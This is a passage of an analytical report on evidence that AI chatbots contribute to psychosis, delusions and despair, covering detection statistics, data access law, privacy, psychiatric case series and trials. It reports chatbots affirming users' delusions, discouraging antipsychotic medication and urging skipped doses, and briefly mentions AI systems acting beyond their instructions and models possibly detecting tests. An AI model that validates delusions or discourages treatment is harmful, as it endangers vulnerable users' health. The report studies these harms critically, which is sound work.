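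Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the new models, because the mix of users giving feedback may also have changed.

### When most flags are wrong

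Rare events are difficult to count with an imperfect detector. Suppose 0.07 percent of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier catches 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9 percent of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 700 users with signs | 630 | 70 |
| 999,300 users without signs | 999 | 998,301 |

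Of the 1,629 flags, 630 (about 39 percent) are correct, so most of the people flagged are well, even though the classifier is very good. Estimating the rate by counting flags would also give 0.16 percent, more than twice the true figure.

A company that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

The correction gives (0.163 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.07 percent here. But a tiny error in the false alarm rate would make that result badly wrong. Even if no users had psychosis, a classifier with 99.93 percent specificity would flag 0.07 percent of them, so an uncorrected estimate of that size could in principle consist entirely of false alarms.

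Reviewers can estimate false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, about one in 14,000 unflagged users is a missed case, so a team that read the chats of 10,000 of them might well find none. People who describe their delusions calmly or use euphemisms for suicide would be the easiest to miss, and missing them would make the estimate too low.

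### The missing comparison

The biggest gap in these audits is the lack of transcripts from people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. If chatbots affirmed 65 percent of those people's messages too, affirmation alone couldn't explain why the 19 became ill and the others didn't, though it might still have harmed those who were already vulnerable.

A good comparison would match each harmed user with several unharmed ones who used the same product and model in the same months and sent about as many messages. Researchers would interview both groups about their mental health before and after, so that nobody was counted as unharmed just because they never complained.

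Researchers comparing the logs of users who were harmed with those of users who stayed well would also have to use messages from before anyone became delusional. Once a person is delusional, their messages change, and the chatbot's replies change with them. The most informative messages are those in which someone first mentions an odd idea, such as a pattern in the numbers they keep seeing. Many people who stay well have such ideas too, so researchers could collect these first mentions from both groups, hide everything that came later, and have judges rate the chatbot's replies without knowing who was harmed.

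If users who later became ill had received more validation than other users after similar first mentions of delusions or despair, that would be the best transcript evidence so far that the replies contributed to the harm. If the replies were alike, differences between the users would be a more likely explanation. Sending both groups' first mentions to a single model would show whether the harmed users' wording had prompted the extra validation.

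If validation makes people use a chatbot more, and long hours with it contribute to their illness, comparing only equally heavy users would hide that part of the effect. The researchers should therefore repeat the analysis with people who used the chatbot equally often at the start, however much they used it later.

If 80 percent of harmed users and 50 percent of unharmed users had received a validating reply to their first odd idea, the study would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Thirty-nine is roughly twice the number of harmed users that Moore and colleagues had.

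## How researchers get access to conversation data

To compare harmed users with similar users who stayed well, researchers need chat logs from both groups. Only the companies hold everyone's conversations. Outside researchers rely on logs that users donate, that companies choose to share, or that courts and regulators can order released, so they can test some explanations much better than others.

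### Logs from users

The 19 delusional users' logs came from donations. Moore and colleagues ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 that invited people to describe their experience and upload their chats. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, provided more logs after removing identifying details. It passed on no demographic information. Every survey question was optional, and only four of the 19 people, all between 30 and 55, gave details such as age and gender. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and they couldn't identify the model used by nine of the participants.

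Donated chat logs help researchers study how a conversation develops, but they rarely include a medical history, so they are poor evidence about the user's illness. They also leave out people who are too ill or too ashamed to donate, and people who still believe what the chatbot told them and see nothing to report.

Researchers could use privacy law to get conversations from people who came to no harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and California has a similar law. Researchers could recruit a random sample of chatbot users, ask them to request their files, and interview them about their health. This is probably the most practical way for outsiders to build the missing comparison group, though many people would refuse. The right arguably covers the experiment group to which a company assigned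 the user, but it doesn't cover a system prompt that everyone received. The EU regulation also doesn't cover the dead, so after a suicide the family may need the person's password or a court order.

### Public chat collections

Researchers have published large collections of chats from websites that offered free access to chatbots. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million conversations and record which model wrote the replies. Outsiders can therefore compare models on messages from ordinary users, most of whom presumably came to no harm.

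These collections are much less useful for studying delusions. If conversations that severely distort a user's view of reality were as common in them as Anthropic found with Claude, about 1 in 1,300, a million conversations would contain roughly 770. Most chats in the collections last only a few exchanges, and the websites had no memory feature like ChatGPT's, so researchers can't use them to study the effects of months of use or stored memories. People may also withhold their strangest ideas if they know strangers may read their messages.

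### What companies share

Companies give outside researchers money and access to models more readily than they share conversations. An OpenAI grant programme for mental health research helped fund *DelusionEval*, the replay study. Moore and colleagues still relied on donated logs, and they list the small number of transcripts as a limitation. The funding is worth disclosing, although it evidently didn't stop the researchers from publishing poor results for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

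Researchers can do more in a partnership with a chatbot company. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly studied emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI ran automated classifiers over millions of conversations, while MIT ran a separate trial with volunteers. Outside partners can influence the research questions, but the company still controls the raw data.

Companies can also analyse conversations without having staff read them. In Anthropic's Clio system, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. A company could use methods like this to test nearly every explanation, because it also has the model checkpoints, system prompts and experiment records. But outsiders can't check the results, and a minimum group size can hide rare patterns.

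### What courts can obtain

Courts can force a company to hand over conversations. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds. The order doesn't give researchers access to the data.

In lawsuits over a death, the family often has the chat log. The company's internal records would be more informative, since they could show what it rewarded in training and what its tests found before release. Such evidence may stay private if the parties settle. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case, and that similar cases in three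 other states also appeared headed for resolution. Six days after the settlement order, a lawyer at her firm asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for its internal records on harm to children from AI. Even if such records became public, the lawsuits would still be a sample selected on the outcome.

### European law and the question of chat

The most promising legal route is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks" in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply. The risks that OpenAI must assess include negative effects on users' mental well-being, so a study of chatbots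 validating delusions and despair would seem to qualify.

It's unclear whether researchers could obtain ordinary conversations, because the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts, "including by searching the web". *Between Search and Platform* (2026), written before the decision, describes how such services blur the law's categories.

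Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets the designation narrowly, saying it should cover a request for the names of local election candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026) likewise refers to "ChatGPT search". Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, warns in Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* that the strictest duties don't cover some of the chatbot's risks.

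Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see more room for access. They argue that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. ChatGPT didn't need to search the web to tell Micky Small about her past lives, so a narrow reading of the decision could exclude the conversations that researchers need to study delusions.

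If the broader reading prevails, researchers could ask for more than transcripts. The Commission's 2025 rules on these requests list A/B test results as an example of data they can seek. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate Google's AI Overviews. A separate provision gives unvetted researchers a right to publicly accessible data, but this doesn't cover private chats.

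Most companion apps are too small to be covered by the data-access rules in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Replika's developer reported just over 40 million users in total in 2025. Researchers therefore can't use Article 40 to compare Replika with ChatGPT.

### What American regulators collect

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information, including how they test for and monitor harm. The inquiry could reveal a lot about product choices, but it leaves out adults, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. The FTC began a similar study of social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September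 2024.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, links it to increasingly autonomous systems that have acted beyond their instructions. The FTC has given no details, so the investigation may be unrelated to delusions or despair.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts. As enacted, it also requires them to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The reports must describe these protocols and state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year, but may not contain personal information.

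A count of referrals can't show how often a chatbot failed to make one. A company that reports 10,000 referrals might have answered 11,000 messages from users in crisis, or 100,000. Referrals would also rise if more users were in crisis, even if the chatbot got no better at responding. The law doesn't require companies to count replies that affirmed a user's despair or to count delusional conversations.

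Other states may add their own rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance. Research would also be harder if each state defined a crisis or a referral differently.

### Reporting harm as doctors report side effects

Chatbots have no equivalent of the national databases where patients and doctors can report an illness that follows taking a medicine, even if they aren't sure the medicine caused it. The US Food and Drug Administration hasn't authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Companies offer general-purpose chatbots as consumer software, outside the reporting rules for medical devices.

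Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and health authorities. They also want the reports to cover borderline events, in which the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm. Those events would supply part of the missing comparison group.

Drug regulators look for warning signs by comparing the reports about one product with the reports about others:

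reporting ratio = (share of this product's reports that mention the problem) ÷ (share of other products' reports that mention it).

If 60 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, and 80 of 4,000 reports about other chatbots do, the ratio is 6 percent ÷ 2 percent = 3. A sudden rise after a model update would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the update caused harm, because news coverage can also prompt reports. Like the lawsuits, the reports couldn't be used to calculate the risk per user.

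### What researchers need besides the text

A transcript contains what the user and the chatbot wrote. To test the rival explanations, researchers also need information about the product and the user.

| Field | Question it helps answer | Explanations it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Did the replies change when the model did? | Preference training, earlier training |
| System prompt | Did standing instructions shape the reply? | Product choices |
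| Memory contents | Did the model already have the delusion from earlier chats? | Product choices, conversation, failure to act |
| Experiment arm | Which users received a different version by chance? | Whichever the experiment varied |
| Usage before the crisis | Did heavy use or symptoms come first? | Conversation, user's illness |
| Health records | Was the person ill before, and did they become ill afterwards? | User's illness |

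Companies have the first five of these, at least for recent chats, but hospitals and insurers hold the health records.

Missing fields in a dataset can reverse a result. In the stretches of conversation that Moore and colleagues selected for *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o wrote 63.7 percent of the original replies and other known models wrote 9.9 percent. The model behind the remaining 26.4 percent is unknown. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 such replies, GPT-4o would look worse if half of its 637 replies endorsed a delusion, compared with 30 percent of the 99 from other known models. But if other models also wrote all 264 unlabelled replies, and 70 percent of those endorsed a delusion, the true rate for models other than GPT-4o would be 59 percent, higher than GPT-4o's 50 percent.

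### The dispute over privacy

Removing names doesn't make a chat log anonymous. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million web searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. A long conversation reveals much more. If a log contains three independent facts about its author, each true of one person in a hundred, only about eight people in a city of 8 million will fit all three. Some people who donated logs to Moore and colleagues had also appeared in news stories, so a reader could match their logs to the stories.

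For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details, and then eight members of the team checked the extracts by hand. They judged that they couldn't reliably de-identify longer histories, so they withheld those. Privacy therefore makes it harder to test the conversation account in particular, which concerns what happens over hundreds of messages. The paper is inconsistent about whether even the short extracts are available. It describes the data as available online in one place and as unreleased in another, while its ethics statement promises reviewed extracts under a data use agreement. The replacement names, some with professional titles, may also have let the models detect that they were being tested.

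Consent is also difficult. Two of the 19 people felt they needed to share their delusional discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. Someone in that state might eagerly donate every message and regret it after recovering. Researchers could ask again after recovery, but that would exclude people who never recover. The relatives and colleagues who appear in the chats, perhaps as suspected conspirators, have usually not consented.

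Keeping the data closed also prevents outsiders from checking the classifier behind OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania among its users, and OpenAI is defending lawsuits over conversations of the same kind. Companies also decide which results to publish. Moore and colleagues want them to commit to publishing their safety experiments whatever the outcome. That would help, but readers would still have to trust the companies' choice of what to measure.

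### Secure research environments

In a secure research environment, the data stay on a protected server, approved researchers send in their analysis code, and staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already study millions of patients' health records this way through OpenSAFELY. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, used a similar arrangement to link people's ChatGPT use to their occupations, and only grouped results left the server.

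A study of chatbots and psychosis could link conversations to hospital records through an independent body that replaces names with matching codes. The researchers would run a judge model on the chats inside the environment where the linked data is held. A few clinicians would still have to read some of the chats there, ideally with the users' consent, to find out how often the model was wrong.

Some privacy protections work badly for rare outcomes. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to every published count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. At a strict setting, the noise might have a standard deviation of 14. That hardly matters for a count of 700 users with signs of psychosis, but it could badly distort a count of 30 who went to hospital. Researchers might have to use less noise and compensate with tighter control over who can use the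 data.

Researchers using a secure environment also can't see conversations that a company never put into it. An auditor with access to the company's systems would have to check that the data include conversations from deleted accounts, withdrawn model versions and users who left during an experiment.

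## Psychiatric case reports and case series

A psychiatric case report describes one patient in detail, and a case series collects several. The treating psychiatrist can find out when the first symptoms appeared, how the person had been sleeping, which drugs they had taken, and whether they or their relatives had been ill before. The psychiatrist also sees what happens after treatment. Donated chat logs rarely come with a medical history.

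Clinicians use these reports to examine whether a chatbot started a psychosis, worsened one, or only appeared in its content. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, and two co-authors distinguish four roles a chatbot can play, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). It can be a catalyst of new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author that develops the delusion with the user, or an object that the delusion is about. Because a chatbot answers the user, it could play any of these roles, whereas a television can only be an object.

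### Twenty-eight patients at one medical centre

The most detailed series is Bergson and colleagues' study of cases at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which also provided the evidence on cases before and after GPT-4o. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, highlights its finding that 61 percent of the "AI psychosis" cases were in people having their first episode of psychosis.

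Bergson and colleagues searched psychiatric records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept the patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. This left 73 patients, according to *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026). The researchers sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis (chatbot use worsened the symptoms) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
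| AI in the delusion, but no chatbot use on record | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Chance would not easily produce these differences. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger, and more of them had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, which doctors often use when they can't yet tell which illness a patient has. The groups didn't differ detectably in earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

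Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the researchers judged that the chatbot was an amplifier for 18, an object for six, a catalyst for three and a co-author for one. So they judged that it was something other than a catalyst in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) mentions that nobody has clinically validated the rating system, so these judgements are uncertain.

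Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If she is right, the illness leads them to the chatbot, and the chatbot then makes the illness worse.

### How to interpret the share of first episodes

A share of 61 percent sounds high, but it needs a comparison with all psychosis patients at the same centre. If *f* is the share of those patients who are in a first episode, then

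rate of AI psychosis in first episodes ÷ rate in later episodes = (17 ÷ 11) × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*.

Reports on the study don't give *f*, so the table tries three values.

| First episodes among all psychosis patients | First episodes expected among 28 cases | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 16.8 | 1.0 |

If 60 percent of the centre's psychosis patients were in a first episode, the share among the 28 cases would not be unusual. With so few cases, the underlying share could also plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 76 percent.

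Even a ratio of 6 wouldn't show that chatbots caused the first episodes. Suppose first-episode patients are twice as likely to use chatbots heavily, because they are younger. Suppose also that clinicians are three times as likely to ask them about it, because they are looking for the cause of a new illness. If clinicians who learned of heavy use blamed the chatbot equally often in both groups, first-episode patients would have six times the rate of recorded AI psychosis even if chatbots had harmed nobody.

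The share of first episodes can also hide a real effect. If a hospital treats 100 first episodes and 400 relapses a year, and chatbots increase both by a tenth, it will treat 110 and 440, and the share of first episodes will still be 20 percent. To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers need to compare chatbot users with non-users.

### What medical notes leave out

A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, looked for harm of every kind, including suicidal thoughts. According to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026), the team searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, which two researchers read independently.

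The series includes 38 patients with possible harm from chatbot use. Delusions had worsened in 11. In six, suicidal thoughts seemed to have worsened or the patient had asked a chatbot about ways to self-harm, and five had used one to count calories obsessively. Other patients used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful: 32 to understand their symptoms, talk about their problems or feel less lonely, and 20 for practical tasks. The series contains very little evidence about chatbots validating despair, since asking a chatbot for a method of self-harm is different from having it agree that life is hopeless.

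Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes must have missed many users. If one in ten of the patients used ChatGPT, that would be 5,400 people, and the notes mention only 126, about one in 43. Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". Harmed patients are probably more likely to mention the chatbot than patients who used it harmlessly, so we can't estimate the total harmed by multiplying the 38 harmed patients in the notes by 43, which gives about 1,600. If the notes included half of the harmed patients, the true number would be 76.

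The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, and news coverage has probably contributed to that awareness. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, based a review on 20 media reports because there were no published clinical cases when he started. Morrin and a colleague had already seen patients whose chatbots confirmed their delusions, so press coverage did not create the phenomenon. Torous, however, expected a wave of such patients in his clinic after reading the news, and it never came.

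Pooling published cases doesn't solve the problem of recognition, and it can introduce new errors. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, for example, includes an expert commentary and a literature review among its numbered "cases", so the total is not a count of patients.

### Testing one case as a suspected drug reaction

When doctors suspect that a medicine has made someone ill, they typically ask whether the symptoms followed the medicine, whether they improved when the patient stopped taking it, whether they returned when the patient resumed it, and whether anything else could explain them. The same questions can help when the suspected cause is a chatbot, and *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to try them.

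The patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using GPT-4o. Among other things, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later, "You're not crazy." A few hours after that, doctors admitted her to hospital with the delusion that she could communicate with him.

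Ms. A recovered in seven days, but three months later the delusion returned, along with a belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. The table shows what else had changed.

| | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Heavy use | Probably none | Heavy use |
| Sleep | Very little | Sleep medication as needed | Little, because of air travel |
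| Stimulant (methylphenidate) | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant (venlafaxine) | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |

The timing is consistent with the chatbot having played a role. Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie* reports that Pierre told Live Science the idea of communicating with the brother first appeared during the night of immersive use. However, Ms. A had asked about an AI version of him that she was "supposed to find", wording that could already have been an early sign. Her sleep loss also began before she used the chatbot.

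The chatbot could also explain her improvement and relapse, but sleep loss and the stimulant could explain them just as well. All five rows of the table changed together, so the case can't show which change mattered. The relapse is particularly weak evidence that validation was responsible. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They accept that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot, but conclude from the chat logs that it helped the first delusion to form.

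Both conclusions could be right. Sleep loss and the stimulant might have made Ms. A psychotic while the chatbot influenced what she believed and how firmly she believed it.

Chatbots may also do harm partly through sleep loss. If chatting kept Ms. A awake, and lack of sleep then made her psychotic, the chatbot would be a cause of her illness even though what it said might not be. Even a chatbot that questioned every delusion could do the same harm if people stayed up all night arguing with it.

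### Three patients described in 2026

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case with a more obvious alternative cause. A man in his thirties took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours over six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT about what he believed was a spiritual awakening. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the likelier cause of his psychosis. His doctors restricted his chatbot use at the same time as they gave him medication and restored his sleep.

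ChatGPT's influence on his treatment is easier to trace. In the transcript, it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason. He might have refused anyway, but a clinician heard this reason at the time and could compare it with the chatbot's words.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him when he entered a programme for first-episode psychosis. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little, and his parents reported that he now spent most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His delusions weakened over about three months, after his doctors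 switched him to long-acting injections and agreed with him on limits to his chatbot use. His stability closely followed how well he kept to the injections.

His symptoms began before the heavy use, as the illness explanation predicts, but the chatbot may still have prolonged his illness. His case also shows why the label "first episode" doesn't mean a chatbot started the psychosis.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before her parents brought her to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. The log contained thousands of messages, and some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she probably also had a viral illness, had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and had a family history of mood disorders. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed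 bipolar disorder. Her first episode might therefore have been the start of an illness that would have appeared without a chatbot. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot, so lost sleep could have made the episode start earlier.

### Artificial intelligence as the subject of a delusion

The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that delusions have drawn on new technology for more than a century. A delusion about AI is therefore not evidence that a chatbot contributed to it.

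In the Vanderbilt records, as many patients had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use as had AI psychosis. Some patients with no recorded use may have used a chatbot without telling anyone, but a person can also come to believe that an AI is watching them after reading the news. Clinicians need the chat log to see whether the chatbot supplied parts of the delusion, and relatives or earlier medical notes to learn whether the patient already held those beliefs.

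### What clinicians could record next

Clinicians in several countries have treated people whose chatbots supported their delusions or advised them against treatment. These cases establish a pattern worth measuring, though *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, rightly notes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish a cause.

A better series would start with every patient who comes to a clinic with psychosis, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot. Staff would ask them all the same questions and record:

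- when the first symptom appeared, according to the patient and someone who knows them well
- when heavy chatbot use began, and what the patient used it for
- how much the patient slept on each of the preceding nights
- which drugs and medicines the patient had taken, with a drug test where possible
- the chat log and the model, if the patient agrees to share them
- the date on which each treatment began and chatbot use stopped or resumed.

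Asking every patient would prevent news coverage from determining who is asked, and it would supply the missing *f*. The dates would also help separate causes that changed together in Ms. A's case. Some patients will sleep normally again while still using a chatbot, and others will stop using it before they start medication. Researchers could compare how quickly delusions fade in the two groups, though patients who stop using a chatbot early may already be less ill.

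Researchers could distinguish the effects of validation from those of lost sleep by comparing patients who had spent equally long nights talking to a chatbot. Before the patients became ill, some of their chatbots would have affirmed an odd idea and others would have questioned it. If the patients whose chatbots affirmed the idea went on to hold it more firmly, sleep loss alone would be a poor explanation.

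## Comparing chatbot users with non-users

Psychiatric case reports can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of illness. A comparison of users with non-users could, but only if researchers can rule out that people who are already vulnerable use chatbots more. No published study seems to have made this comparison for diagnosed psychosis or suicide. Researchers have so far compared milder outcomes, such as loneliness and well-being.

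### Four study designs

| Design | What researchers compare | Main bias it reduces | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control study | Earlier chatbot use of ill people and of well people from the same population | Selection on the outcome | Faulty memories of past use; confounding |
| Cohort study | Later illness in users and non-users who all seemed well at the start | Faulty memories; obvious reverse causation | Confounding; unnoticed early symptoms; dropout |
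| Within-person study | The same person's periods of heavier and lighter use | Confounding by anything constant, such as genes or childhood | Changes in a person's life, such as a break-up |
| Randomised trial | People whom chance assigned to different kinds or amounts of use | Confounding and reverse causation | Dropout; participants who ignore their assignment |

Suppose a case-control study finds that 40 of 100 patients with a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot for more than an hour a day, compared with 25 of 100 well people. The odds of heavy use are then twice as high among the patients ((40 ÷ 60) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) = 2). For a rare illness, this ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk in heavy users divided by the risk in everyone else. But patients and their families are looking for an explanation, so they may remember chatbot use better than well people do. Using account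 records instead of memory would avoid that problem.

Following people over time isn't enough for a within-person study if everyone starts using the chatbot at the beginning. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, for four weeks. Their sleep and life satisfaction improved slightly, and their grandiosity (an inflated view of oneself) didn't change. But people often download such an app when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. The result on grandiosity is mildly reassuring, but it rests on a single question and has no comparison group.

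### The trial of 981 ChatGPT users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with free conversation, daily personal topics or daily non-personal topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive chatting, but did not measure delusions.

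The researchers also let participants decide how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 to nearly 28. Those who spent more time were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and each person's starting level. This is only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the amount of use wasn't randomised. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness in the first week wouldn't account for that. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the same objection to reading the link as an effect of heavy use.

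In the first version of the paper, the randomised comparisons found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. In the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The first analysis compared people at the same level of daily use, which may have contributed to the difference. The assigned condition affected how long people talked, which was 4.4 minutes a day by text and 5.6 or 6.2 by voice. Ten minutes of typing a day was therefore more unusual than ten minutes of talking, and people who typed that long may have had a greater need for company. When researchers adjust for something the assignment changed, they are no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups.

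Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the null result doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that without a group of non-users, they can't tell an effect of ChatGPT from an effect of the season. They also measured their baseline for dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so it would already include any effect of that week.

### Trials that randomised use itself

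Other researchers have randomly decided who gets a chatbot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes a three-week trial in which 147 people each received a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or nothing. Symptoms fell in both chatbot groups, though most participants skipped some sessions. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a four-week trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot in which 106 of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating received access to it and daily prompts to use it.

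Skipped sessions can bias a trial if the people who stop are the ones who feel worse, just as switching products can bias a study of an update. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app at several universities, avoided this by analysing all participants in their randomly assigned groups, however much they used the app. Sense of belonging improved among students assigned the app and stayed fairly flat among the others.

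We can learn little from these trials about a general chatbot that agrees with delusions, because the trials were short and most of the products were built to improve mental health. The 185 people in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), whose cases all involved reported harm, used chatbots for a median of 12 months. This suggests that a trial of three to six weeks could end before much of the harm would appear. But we can't infer how long a chatbot takes to cause harm, because nobody knows how long similar people used one without trouble.

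### A year with Character AI

Longer studies risk losing participants. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with others.

It is unclear whether sustained companionship came before lower well-being, although the title says that it "predicts" it. After adjusting for earlier well-being and later use, the researchers found no significant direct link between heavier use at the start and well-being a year later. The association was indirect, through later use, which they measured in the same survey as later well-being. People who had become unhappy during the year may therefore have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers also measured time spent with other people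 only in the second survey, so they can't show that chatting displaced it.

Most people who dropped out did so because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them, but the dropout wasn't random. For each standard deviation of extra chatbot use at the start, a person's odds of returning were about 37 percent lower. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, using what they knew about the people who left. The correction can't recover what happened to those people afterwards, and someone who went into hospital with psychosis would probably not have filled in the second survey. The study also had no group of people who had never used a companion chatbot.

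### Replika users and their matches on Reddit

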